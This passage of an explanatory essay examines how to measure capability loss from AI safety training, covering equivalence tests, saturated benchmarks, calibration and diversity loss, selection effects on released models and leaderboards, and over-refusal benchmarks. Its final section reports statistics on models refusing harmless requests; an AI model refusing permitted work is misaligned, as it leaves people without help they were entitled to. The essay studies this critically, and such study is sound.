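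Safety training may well change more answers than compression does. If so, measuring the capability loss it causes would require even larger tests. With one answer per question, GPQA Diamond can rarely rule out a loss of 2 points or more.

Some researchers already test for equivalence. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the American law school entrance exam, uses a 2-point equivalence test on a set of 1,037 questions but not on an official exam of 77, where the test would be too weak. In *MoE-Sieve* (2026), a more efficient fine-tuning method averaged 0.3 points better than the standard one on one task over eight training runs. It still failed the 2-point equivalence test because the runs varied so much that the confidence interval for the difference extended from −2.04 to +2.64.

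A model can pass an equivalence test despite a real loss if the margin is too wide. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean. With a margin of 10 points, all 12 models that scored high enough for a meaningful comparison passed the equivalence test, including four with detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin may suit a comparison of languages, but it would be far too wide for safety training, because a true loss the size of SafeChain's on GPQA would fall within it.

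Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression had caused no meaningful loss. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with question-by-question results for the relevant tests. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and many are probably true. Papers on safety training make the same kind of claim when they report a "marginal effect" or "only minimal degradation". Mou and colleagues do use a numerical threshold, 2%, but comparing a measured change with a threshold isn't an equivalence test, because it ignores the uncertainty in the measurement.

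### Tests that are too easy

Adding questions to a test doesn't help much if the model finds nearly all of them easy, because a good model and a mediocre one will both answer them correctly. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

Suppose safety training cuts a model's odds of answering any question correctly by 40%. This reduction is the same in every row of this invented example, and only the difficulty of the test changes.

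| Score before | Score after | Loss in points | Chance of detecting the loss with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 5.6 | 76% |
| 98% | 96.7% | 1.3 | 25% |

As scores approach the maximum, they become less noisy, but the drop caused by a loss of capability shrinks even faster than the noise. The larger models in the LSAT study scored between 92% and 100%, so the exam would be a poor test of what safety training had done to them. Very hard tests also miss losses, because scores start too low to fall much. The raw 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gets 11% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions offer ten possible answers, so its score is already close to what guessing would get.

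Saturation can also make larger models look immune. If a small model falls from 50% to 37.5% and a large one from 98% to 96.7%, the odds of a correct answer fall by 40% for both, yet the loss seems to disappear with size. Bai and colleagues' benchmarks were mostly far from saturated for their models, so saturation doesn't account for their result, but it is a reason to distrust the same pattern on an easy test today.

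### What an average conceals

MMLU covers 57 subjects. If safety training lowered a model's accuracy by 20 points in two of them, say virology and clinical medicine, and didn't affect the other 55, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.7 points, which most papers would report as negligible.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran into this problem when measuring dispositions, such as a model's willingness to accept human oversight, instead of abilities. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

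If every subject is tested separately, about three of 57 will show a "significant" change by chance. A researcher can avoid this by naming the suspect subjects before looking at the results. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests choosing subjects where harmless questions resemble the ones the model learned to refuse. Kaplan, who picked two dispositions because they had changed in the preliminary run, took another good precaution by writing new questions for them and reporting only the results from those questions.

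Average scores can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in 145 of them the two scores were identical. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model failed 34 that the original had answered correctly and solved 34 that the original had missed.

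Some answers would change even without safety training, because many models answer the same question differently when asked twice. Changed answers therefore don't necessarily mean that the model lost one skill and gained another. Kaplan suggests first comparing two runs of an unchanged model to see how much change to expect from chance. A safety-trained model that changes many more answers than that deserves a closer look, even if its score stays the same.

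### Losses that appear only under strain

Biologists have found that some trade-offs appear only in bad conditions. According to Bliard and colleagues, studies of several species found no trade-offs among captive animals with unlimited food. Their own analysis covered 597 litters of yellow-bellied marmots over 42 years. Mothers with larger litters tended to have lighter pups. This relationship was stronger after winters with little snow, which leave hibernating marmots poorly insulated, and in hot summers, which shorten their foraging time. However, the estimates were very uncertain.

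A second population, Soay sheep on a Scottish island, showed the opposite pattern. Ewes generally grew less after having lambs, but in the harshest conditions, with crowding and winter storms, those that had more lambs also grew more. Bliard and colleagues suggest this is because many sheep die in such winters, which leaves more grass for the survivors. The ewes that suffered most from breeding may also have died before anyone could weigh them. Harsh conditions therefore don't always expose a trade-off, though an experiment run only in comfortable conditions can easily miss one.

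Most benchmarks ask short, clear questions and don't limit how much the model can reason. They can miss losses that matter on long tasks, where small errors accumulate. Suppose safety training lowers a model's reliability on each step of a task from 99.5% to 99%. A test of single steps would show a loss of half a percentage point, but on a 100-step task the success rate would fall from 61% to 37% if the model couldn't recover from a mistake. Real agents can often notice and fix their errors, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, a loss too small to detect with any question-and-answer test could matter a great deal to someone who gives a model a day's work.

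Reasoning can also hide the effects of training. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the model behaved normally even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. The experiment measured behaviour, and lost ability may not work the same way. Developers could easily check by testing safety-trained models with reasoning on, shortened and off. Many customers shorten reasoning to save money, so they would encounter a hidden loss before the developer did.

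### The wrong abilities

Everything so far assumes that the test measures the ability in question. Kearns points out that researchers often treat a score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability, although rewording the questions or changing the names in them can shift scores a lot. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A suite of tests can measure mathematics, coding and science well and still leave out abilities that people need. For language models, there are at least three known omissions: the abilities to judge how likely an answer is to be right, admit ignorance, and produce varied answers.

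### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each option. They usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident about every answer but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

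OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model was "highly calibrated", but post-training made its calibration much worse. Post-training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and, more generally, to give answers that people preferred, and OpenAI published no comparison that separates the effects of the two.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured the same effect in open models by comparing raw models with the versions their developers released for chat. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro.

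| Model | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, chat version | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed little, and in mixed directions, while calibration error rose at least fivefold in every model shown and more than thirtyfold in one. The chat versions had become overconfident, which accuracy scores don't measure. On GPQA, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

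Hu and colleagues count overconfidence as part of the alignment tax, but they use "alignment" to mean all training after pretraining, so their results can't show that teaching a model to refuse makes it overconfident.

Other work suggests that calibration depends on the training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the raw model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for assigning accurate probabilities, whereas DPO doesn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that calibration is worst after DPO.

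Preference training in general is therefore the most likely cause, and safety training contributes only to the extent that it uses the same methods. If that is right, teaching refusals by imitation should harm calibration less than teaching them with DPO. Nobody has shown this for refusals. Comparing a DPO run on refusals with a matched control run would show how much of the damage comes from the refusals themselves.

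Much of the damage seems avoidable. Hu and colleagues averaged the parameters of raw and chat models, as Lin and colleagues had done to recover lost accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture of 70% chat model and 30% raw model cut the calibration error on GPQA from 0.32 to 0.065. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 33.0%, but a gain of that size on GPQA could easily be luck, especially since Hu and colleagues picked the best of several mixtures. The drop in calibration error is too large to be luck. Mixing in a model without safety training could weaken the safety training, and toxicity did increase as the share of the raw model grew.

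### Wrong guesses

A score that counts only right answers gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Two models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but differ on the other 40. The first might guess wrongly 24 times and answer "I don't know" 16 times, while the second guesses wrongly twice and answers "I don't know" 38 times. Both score 60%, though most people would much rather rely on the second. How often a model guesses could therefore change greatly during safety training without affecting a standard score.

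Standard scoring can also make honesty look like a loss of capability. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. With four options each, it will get about 10 of those 40 right and score about 70%. If safety training then teaches it to admit when it doesn't know, its score drops to 60%, even though it has lost no knowledge and has stopped giving about 30 wrong answers. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer would fix this, because the model would then score about 60% both before and after training.

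### Variety

A model asked twice for a story may write nearly the same one both times. Such repetition is a problem when a user wants twenty ideas for an experiment, though it hardly matters when they want one good summary of a report.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurements of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's answers, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they generated 16 answers to each of 500 requests and measured how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. On some measures, even their answers to different requests were more alike. However, the RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

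One of the two tasks was summarising Reddit posts, where people judged the summaries on quality. Learning to refuse can't explain a loss of variety on that task, so the cause must be training the model towards the answers people prefer.

More recent studies also link the loss of variety to much more than safety training. Hu and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 3 12B gave less distinct answers to creative requests, and that averaging it with the raw model restored some of the variety. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes Harvard research that used models to simulate populations of different people, for example by asking which colours they associate with certain words. The aligned models had been through RLHF or a variant with AI feedback, which again covers much more than refusals. *The Price of Format* (2025) connects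 the loss of variety to format. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies it in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is meant to improve capability and needn't include any safety content.

A model whose answers become less varied can also become worse at solving problems, but a test that allows one attempt per problem won't detect this. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and another always solves the same 50 and no others. Both score about 50% on a single attempt. Given ten attempts at each problem, the first model will solve nearly all 100, while the second will still solve 50. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically would therefore get about twice as many solved problems from the first model.

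## Which models, checkpoints and results get seen

A developer may train dozens of versions of a model and release one. A research group may try several safety methods and write a paper about the one that worked. Everyone else sees only the released model and the published method. If these were selected based on capability or safety, they can give a false picture of what safety training does, no matter how good the tests are. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and it can hide a loss of capability or make one appear where there is none.

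### A release rule that rejects large losses

A hypothetical developer tries many safety training recipes that differ in data, method and settings. The recipes lower scores on the developer's benchmark by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The developer won't release a model that has lost more than 1 point. If the losses follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the recipes pass, and those raise scores by an average of 0.8 points. An outsider who looked only at released models would conclude that safety training slightly improves capability.

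Whether the outsider is wrong depends on why the recipes' scores differ. If some recipes really do less damage than others, the developer's rule finds them, and customers get models that are 0.8 points better on average. But if every recipe lowers capability by exactly 3 points and the scores differ only by luck with the benchmark's questions, the rule selects lucky scores, and every released model is 3 points worse than before safety training.

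Most cases will fall in between, and animal breeders have a formula for them. A cow with a record milk yield usually owes part of the record to luck, so her daughters tend to give less than she did. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the improvement in the next generation, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and h² is the share of the variation that parents can pass on. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt the equation to language models by replacing inherited differences with real differences between candidates. Here the candidates lose 3 points on average and the chosen ones gain an average of 0.8, so S is 3.8 points.

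| Share of the variance that is real | Apparent change in released models | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 75% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| 0% | +0.8 | −3.0 |

When a model and its safety-trained copy differ on a fifth of the questions in GPQA Diamond, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 3 points. A spread like this developer's could therefore be entirely noise on that test. On a test of 1,000 questions with the same rate of disagreement, the noise would be only 1.4 points, and nearly four-fifths of the variance would come from real differences.

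The developer can check whether the gain is real by testing the released models on fresh questions. A real gain will still be about 0.8 points, while one due to luck will turn into a loss of about 3. Fresh questions can't show whether the recipe would work again, because a lucky training run can produce a truly better model even if the recipe is no better. Testing the recipe requires training with it again.

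Even when a released model has lost no capability in safety training, a budget comparison should count the compute used on models that failed. If one model in four passes, the developer trains about four for each one it can release, and could have used the compute for the other three elsewhere.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, then choose one. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would overstate the model's ability by about 3 points. That would be enough to hide a real 3-point drop caused by safety training.

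Each further try adds less to the overstatement. The best score of two is 1.1 points too high, the best of four 2.1 and the best of 27 4.0. Checkpoints from the same run also share many of their mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for the best of ten checkpoints falls by half, to about 1.5 points.

If a researcher picks the best of ten checkpoints from both the safety run and the control run, selection inflates both scores by roughly the same amount, and the inflation cancels in the comparison. Selecting on only one side biases the comparison, and that side can be the one without safety training. Experiments on safety training usually start from a released model, which its developer may have chosen partly for its benchmark scores. Those scores would then be partly luck, which further training of any kind would tend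 to undo, so part of the measured loss would be a return to the model's true level. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in the experiments on open models, but a control run would remove it.

Selection does more harm when a developer repeats it on the same questions. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. In a preregistered study, they compared the final scores on those questions with accuracy on 600 others. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

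If a change lowers a model's true score by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the apparent gain averages about 1 point, and the developer keeps a change that made the model worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the larger set, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so there were many harmful changes that this kind of rule could accept. A developer who adjusts a safety recipe until the benchmark score recovers follows a similar process, though probably with more benchmark questions and a smaller measurement error.

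Safety scores can be inflated in the same way. If a developer picks the candidate that does best on a safety test, part of its apparent safety is luck, and the loss of capability needed to really reach that level of safety may be larger than reported. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examines a worse possibility, in which the test rewards some harmful traits. The simulated models that scored best on an alignment test contributed most to the next generation. When 10% of traits were drawn from a harmful but high-scoring group, harmful traits that scored well made up 32% of the final population. Eicher gave this group the same average test score as the beneficial group, so selecting on the test could hardly have separated them, and the result mostly follows from that assumption.

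### Selection can also invent a trade-off

The selection effects described so far make safety training appear to reduce capability less than it does. Selection can also create a negative correlation between safety and capability where none existed. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients.

Suppose there are nine models, one for each combination of a safety score of 1, 2 or 3 and a capability score of 1, 2 or 3, so safety and capability are unrelated. If developers release only models whose two scores add up to at least 4, a model with a safety score of 1 needs a capability score of 3 to be released, while a model with a safety score of 3 can have any capability score. The table compares this rule with one that holds back any model whose capability score exceeds its safety score.

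| Safety score | Average capability, all models | Released if the total is at least 4 | Released if capability doesn't exceed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the first rule, capability seems to fall by half a point for each extra point of safety, while under the second, the two seem to rise together. The nine models are the same in both cases, and safety has no effect on capability in any of them. If developers instead required a score of at least 2 on each trait separately, the correlation among the four released models would be zero.

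A stricter selection rule makes the false trade-off stronger. If safety and capability are unrelated and follow bell curves, releasing the top half of models by total score produces a correlation of −0.47, and releasing the top tenth produces −0.71. A researcher who studies only "leading models" may unintentionally apply such a rule, since a model can be considered leading because it is very capable or very safe. Small samples can also produce a false trade-off without any selection. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it vanished when they expanded the sample to 18.

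Developers probably use a mix of these rules. A developer that tolerates weaker safety in a very useful model is roughly using the total, while one that demands stronger safeguards as capability grows is closer to the second rule. Without knowing the mix, we can't tell whether selection has raised or lowered the correlation among released models.

### Animals and plants that die before anyone measures them

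Biologists face the same problem when some organisms die before a study begins. *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments* describes a three-year field experiment by Mojica and Kelly on the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*. Earlier studies had looked only at mature plants and found that those with wider flowers made more seed, which suggested that natural selection favoured large flowers.

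Mojica and Kelly planted out seedlings from lines bred for large or small flowers, so they could count how many from each line died before flowering. Among the survivors, the large-flowered line made twice as much seed, consistent with the earlier work, but its seedlings had died ten times as often. If fewer than about 5% of the small-flowered seedlings died, the large-flowered line would still produce more seed per seedling planted. Above that, it would produce less, even though it would look better in every comparison of adult plants.

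The filter can also act gradually. In *Age-specific reproduction in female pied flycatchers*, birds that bred well also tended to live longer. Suppose half the birds are good breeders, who raise six chicks a year when young and five when old, and the other half are poor breeders, who raise four when young and would raise three when old. If the poor breeders all die before old age, the average is five chicks at both ages, and ageing seems to have no effect. The study found this kind of masking, with a much clearer decline within individuals than across the population.

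The usual remedy is to follow each animal and compare it with itself over time. *The role of viability selection in shaping short‐ and long‐term consequences* did this with Alpine swifts from experimentally enlarged or reduced broods. Individual birds from both groups became less successful at raising young to fledging as they aged. Among birds from enlarged broods, comparisons between individuals showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, which would make sense if hard early conditions had killed the weaker ones.

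If a safety recipe ruins some models and leaves others unharmed, the developer will drop the ruined ones, and the recipe will look harmless in the models that remain. The abandoned training runs are equivalent to the dead seedlings. Comparing each surviving model with its own earlier checkpoint, as with the swifts, correctly measures the recipe's effect on that model. Estimating the recipe's average effect also requires a count of the failures, as in Mojica and Kelly's experiment.

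### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best documented case of selective reporting comes from LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, which rates models by votes between anonymous pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, ten that Google had tested, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see the private ratings and publish only the best version. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same site.

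The two sides disagree about how much this raised ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for testing ten versions and about 50 points for testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

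An experiment on the live site gives a rough estimate of how much luck can raise a rating. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the error ranges overlapped, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such ratings benefits from that error. The ranges extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. At that level of error, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points by luck. More votes would bring the gain closer to Arena's figure, so 100 points looks far too high as an estimate of luck alone.

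Arena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best models. This is fair when the versions really differ. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may well have been real.

Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when no developer tests models privately. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. New entries raised that benchmark's record 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Luck also makes models near the bottom look worse than they are. If the leading model had little safety training and a lower-ranked model had more, the gap between their scores would exaggerate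 how much safety training reduces capability.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tried only one version.

A developer can also choose a different version for each test. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. A developer could hypothetically use this practice to publish a cautious version's safety score next to a less cautious version's mathematics score. The results would show no trade-off, however large the real one was, because the scores came from different models.

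This evidence shows that large developers tested many versions and published few of the results. None of it directly concerns safety training, but it is plausible to infer that developers choose among safety recipes in the same way.

### What laboratories and papers leave out

Researchers sometimes describe their checkpoint selection in enough detail to estimate how much it inflates the final score. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), AI agents search for good training recipes and score most trials on half of each target benchmark. The checkpoint with the highest score is then tested on the whole benchmark, including the half used to select it. In the example with ten equally good checkpoints, this would overstate the final score by about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 if the selection had used every question. The overstatement shrinks by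 less than half because scores on a shorter test are noisier.

Studies of safety methods make similar choices. For one of their models, Li and colleagues tried four training strengths and used the best-scoring one in their main results, and a reader can't tell how much of its advantage was luck.

Selective publication can hide a capability loss even when every number in the published papers is accurately reported. Suppose every safety method lowers capability scores by 3 points, and studies measure that loss with a standard error of 3 points. A group that tests one method has a 16% chance of finding no loss, but testing four raises the chance of at least one such result to about 50%. If the group writes up only that result, readers will learn of a method that appears to cause no loss.

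Papers on new safety methods often say that earlier methods damage capability and then report that the new one barely does. This pattern is consistent with selective publication, but real progress would also produce it, so selective publication remains an inference here. Researchers can also exaggerate capability losses by testing a rival's method with poor settings, which may explain the large losses Li and colleagues reported with SafeChain.

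Readers can check whether publication favours lucky results by comparing papers that use small tests with papers that use large ones, which doesn't require access to anyone's files. Luck affects small tests more, so if publication does favour lucky results, the papers with small tests should report smaller losses. If reported losses are small because methods have truly improved, the size of the test shouldn't matter.

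Yang and Chen adapt an old idea about unpublished studies. A reader usually can't know how many versions a developer tried, but can ask how many it would take for luck to explain the published result. A result that luck could explain after three versions deserves much less trust than one that luck couldn't explain even after 30. The number depends on how alike the hidden versions are. In their illustrations, 27 related versions create as many chances for a lucky result as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

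### Models that stay inside the company

Some models never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). One of them, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than the company's best released model, and staff were using it heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic called this practice a standard part of research, so Model 2 isn't clear evidence that safety determines which models get released.

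For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. These anonymous sources said many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be released safely. On the record, an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

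If the anonymous accounts are right, the companies are holding back models that are very capable but not safe enough, as in the last column of the table of nine models. Safety and capability would then rise together among released models partly because these exceptions are missing. This is an inference from the reports, and nobody outside the companies can check how large the effect is. A company might also train such a model much harder for safety until it could be released. The public would then never see the earlier, more capable version, and only the company could measure how much capability the safety training had removed.

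### How to make selection visible

The most direct remedy is to report every recipe. If the developer with the release rule published all its results, readers would see an average loss of 3 points, a wide spread, and the few recipes that did better. A company that wants to keep its recipes secret could still publish how many it tried and how much capability the model lost with each. For Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended barring developers from withdrawing scores and limiting each developer to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

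Arena has adopted a milder rule. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions before release, but Arena marks the winner's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the luck from the winner's rating, but readers still can't tell from them how many versions failed.

Developers can get the same benefit from questions they hold back until the end. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers saved 16 checkpoints from each training run, compared them on 96 practice games, and tested only the best one on 134 different games. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, rechecked their design decisions on unseen tests. Most of the decisions held up, but *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the development process had overfitted to the MATH benchmark to some extent. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly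 kept four benchmarks out of the suite that guided the development of another open model.

Held-back questions work only until a developer uses them to make choices. A developer who sees a poor final score, changes the recipe and tests again has started selecting on those questions too. Small sets of questions also give imprecise estimates. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from their reported gains, but single estimates were still wrong by about 6 points, more than most of the capability costs researchers try to measure.

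Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, suggest that researchers estimate how well the whole procedure of trying candidates and choosing one performs on new questions, and report that instead of the winner's score. Their method fixes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to favour the better candidates and the other to score the result. For safety training, this would estimate how much capability other developers should expect to lose if they follow the same procedure.

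Researchers can also state in advance how large a loss they would accept as negligible, as an equivalence test requires. That isn't enough when they test several recipes, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. If the true loss is exactly at the accepted limit, that chance is about 5% for one recipe and about 40% for at least one of ten independent recipes. The plan should therefore also fix the number of recipes, or reserve the equivalence test for a single recipe chosen using a separate set of questions.

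Advance plans also make it harder to drop disappointing results. Hu and Tang registered their predictions that larger selection sets would lead to larger real gains and that stricter rules for accepting changes would beat the simple rule. The first prediction held on one task and failed on another, and the stricter rules did no better over whole runs.

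## Refusals and safeguards in deployed models

A model that refuses a harmless question doesn't help the user, even if it could have answered correctly. Researchers can observe this over-refusal in any released model, without access to its training data or earlier checkpoints. They can also study the safeguards that developers put around a finished model. These safeguards can lower the model's scores without changing the model.

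### Harmless questions that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share words with harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. A model could score perfectly on these by answering everything, so the test also has 200 harmful questions, made by changing a few words of the harmless ones. Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with complying, as when a model warned against killing and then suggested ways to kill time at an airport.

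Two of the models were tested both with and without a system prompt, which is text a developer places before a conversation to guide the model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmless questions, full refusal | Harmless questions, partial refusal | Harmful questions, full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 0 |
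| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Without its system prompt, Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless questions and still didn't fully comply with any harmful one. Much of its over-refusal therefore didn't make it safer on these fairly obvious questions. Mistral 7B was much safer with its system prompt but also refused more harmless questions.

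Röttger and colleagues suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, so the models learned to react to the words alone. They couldn't check this because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. Their explanation fits Chen and colleagues' theory that safety training conflicts with capability where harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

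Refusals are hard to score by computer. A simple program that looked for phrases like "I'm sorry" put GPT-4's refusal rate on harmless questions at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% when scored by hand. For example, the program wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless questions properly. They built a much larger test automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that sounded suspicious but were meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The table shows how often some of the 32 models they tested refused requests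 in the hard set.

| Developer | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates exaggerate what ordinary users would see, because the hard set contains only requests that models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set but 73% of the full set, and even the full set consists of requests designed to provoke refusals. The hard set may also include some harmful requests. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of requests that pass the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 in the full set, and selecting refused requests would tend to raise that share in the hard set.

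Across the 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). A correlation between finished models is weak evidence of a trade-off, but Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave four models a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe. All four refused more requests of both kinds, though the balance varied. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. The trade-off isn't fixed, since the GPT-4 models refused many more harmful requests than the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo while refusing about as few harmless ones.

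Later tests are designed to keep up with better models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) expands XSTest's 10 kinds of question to 12 and adds multi-turn conversations in which a model must use the context to recognize that a request is harmless.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests on the company's own test, which covers 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of these requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40%. We can't compare these figures with OR-Bench's, because the requests are different. The system prompt for Anthropic's chat app still raised both Sonnet 4.6's share of safe responses to harmful requests, from 97.7% to 98.3%, and its refusals of harmless requests, from 0.40% to 0.91%.

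### Refusing to answer and being unable to

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly before safety training. Afterwards, it might refuse 25 questions and get 60 of the other 75 right, or it might answer all 100 and get 60 right. Its score falls to 60% either way, and on the affected questions a refusal helps the user no more than a wrong answer does.

But the refusing model is still right on 80% of the questions it answers, so it has probably kept its knowledge. Its users can tell when it hasn't answered, and can rephrase the question or ask someone else. The developer may be able to fix the problem easily, as Meta partly did by dropping Llama 2's system prompt. A model that has lost the ability gives its users 40 wrong answers that may look right, and restoring the ability probably takes more training.

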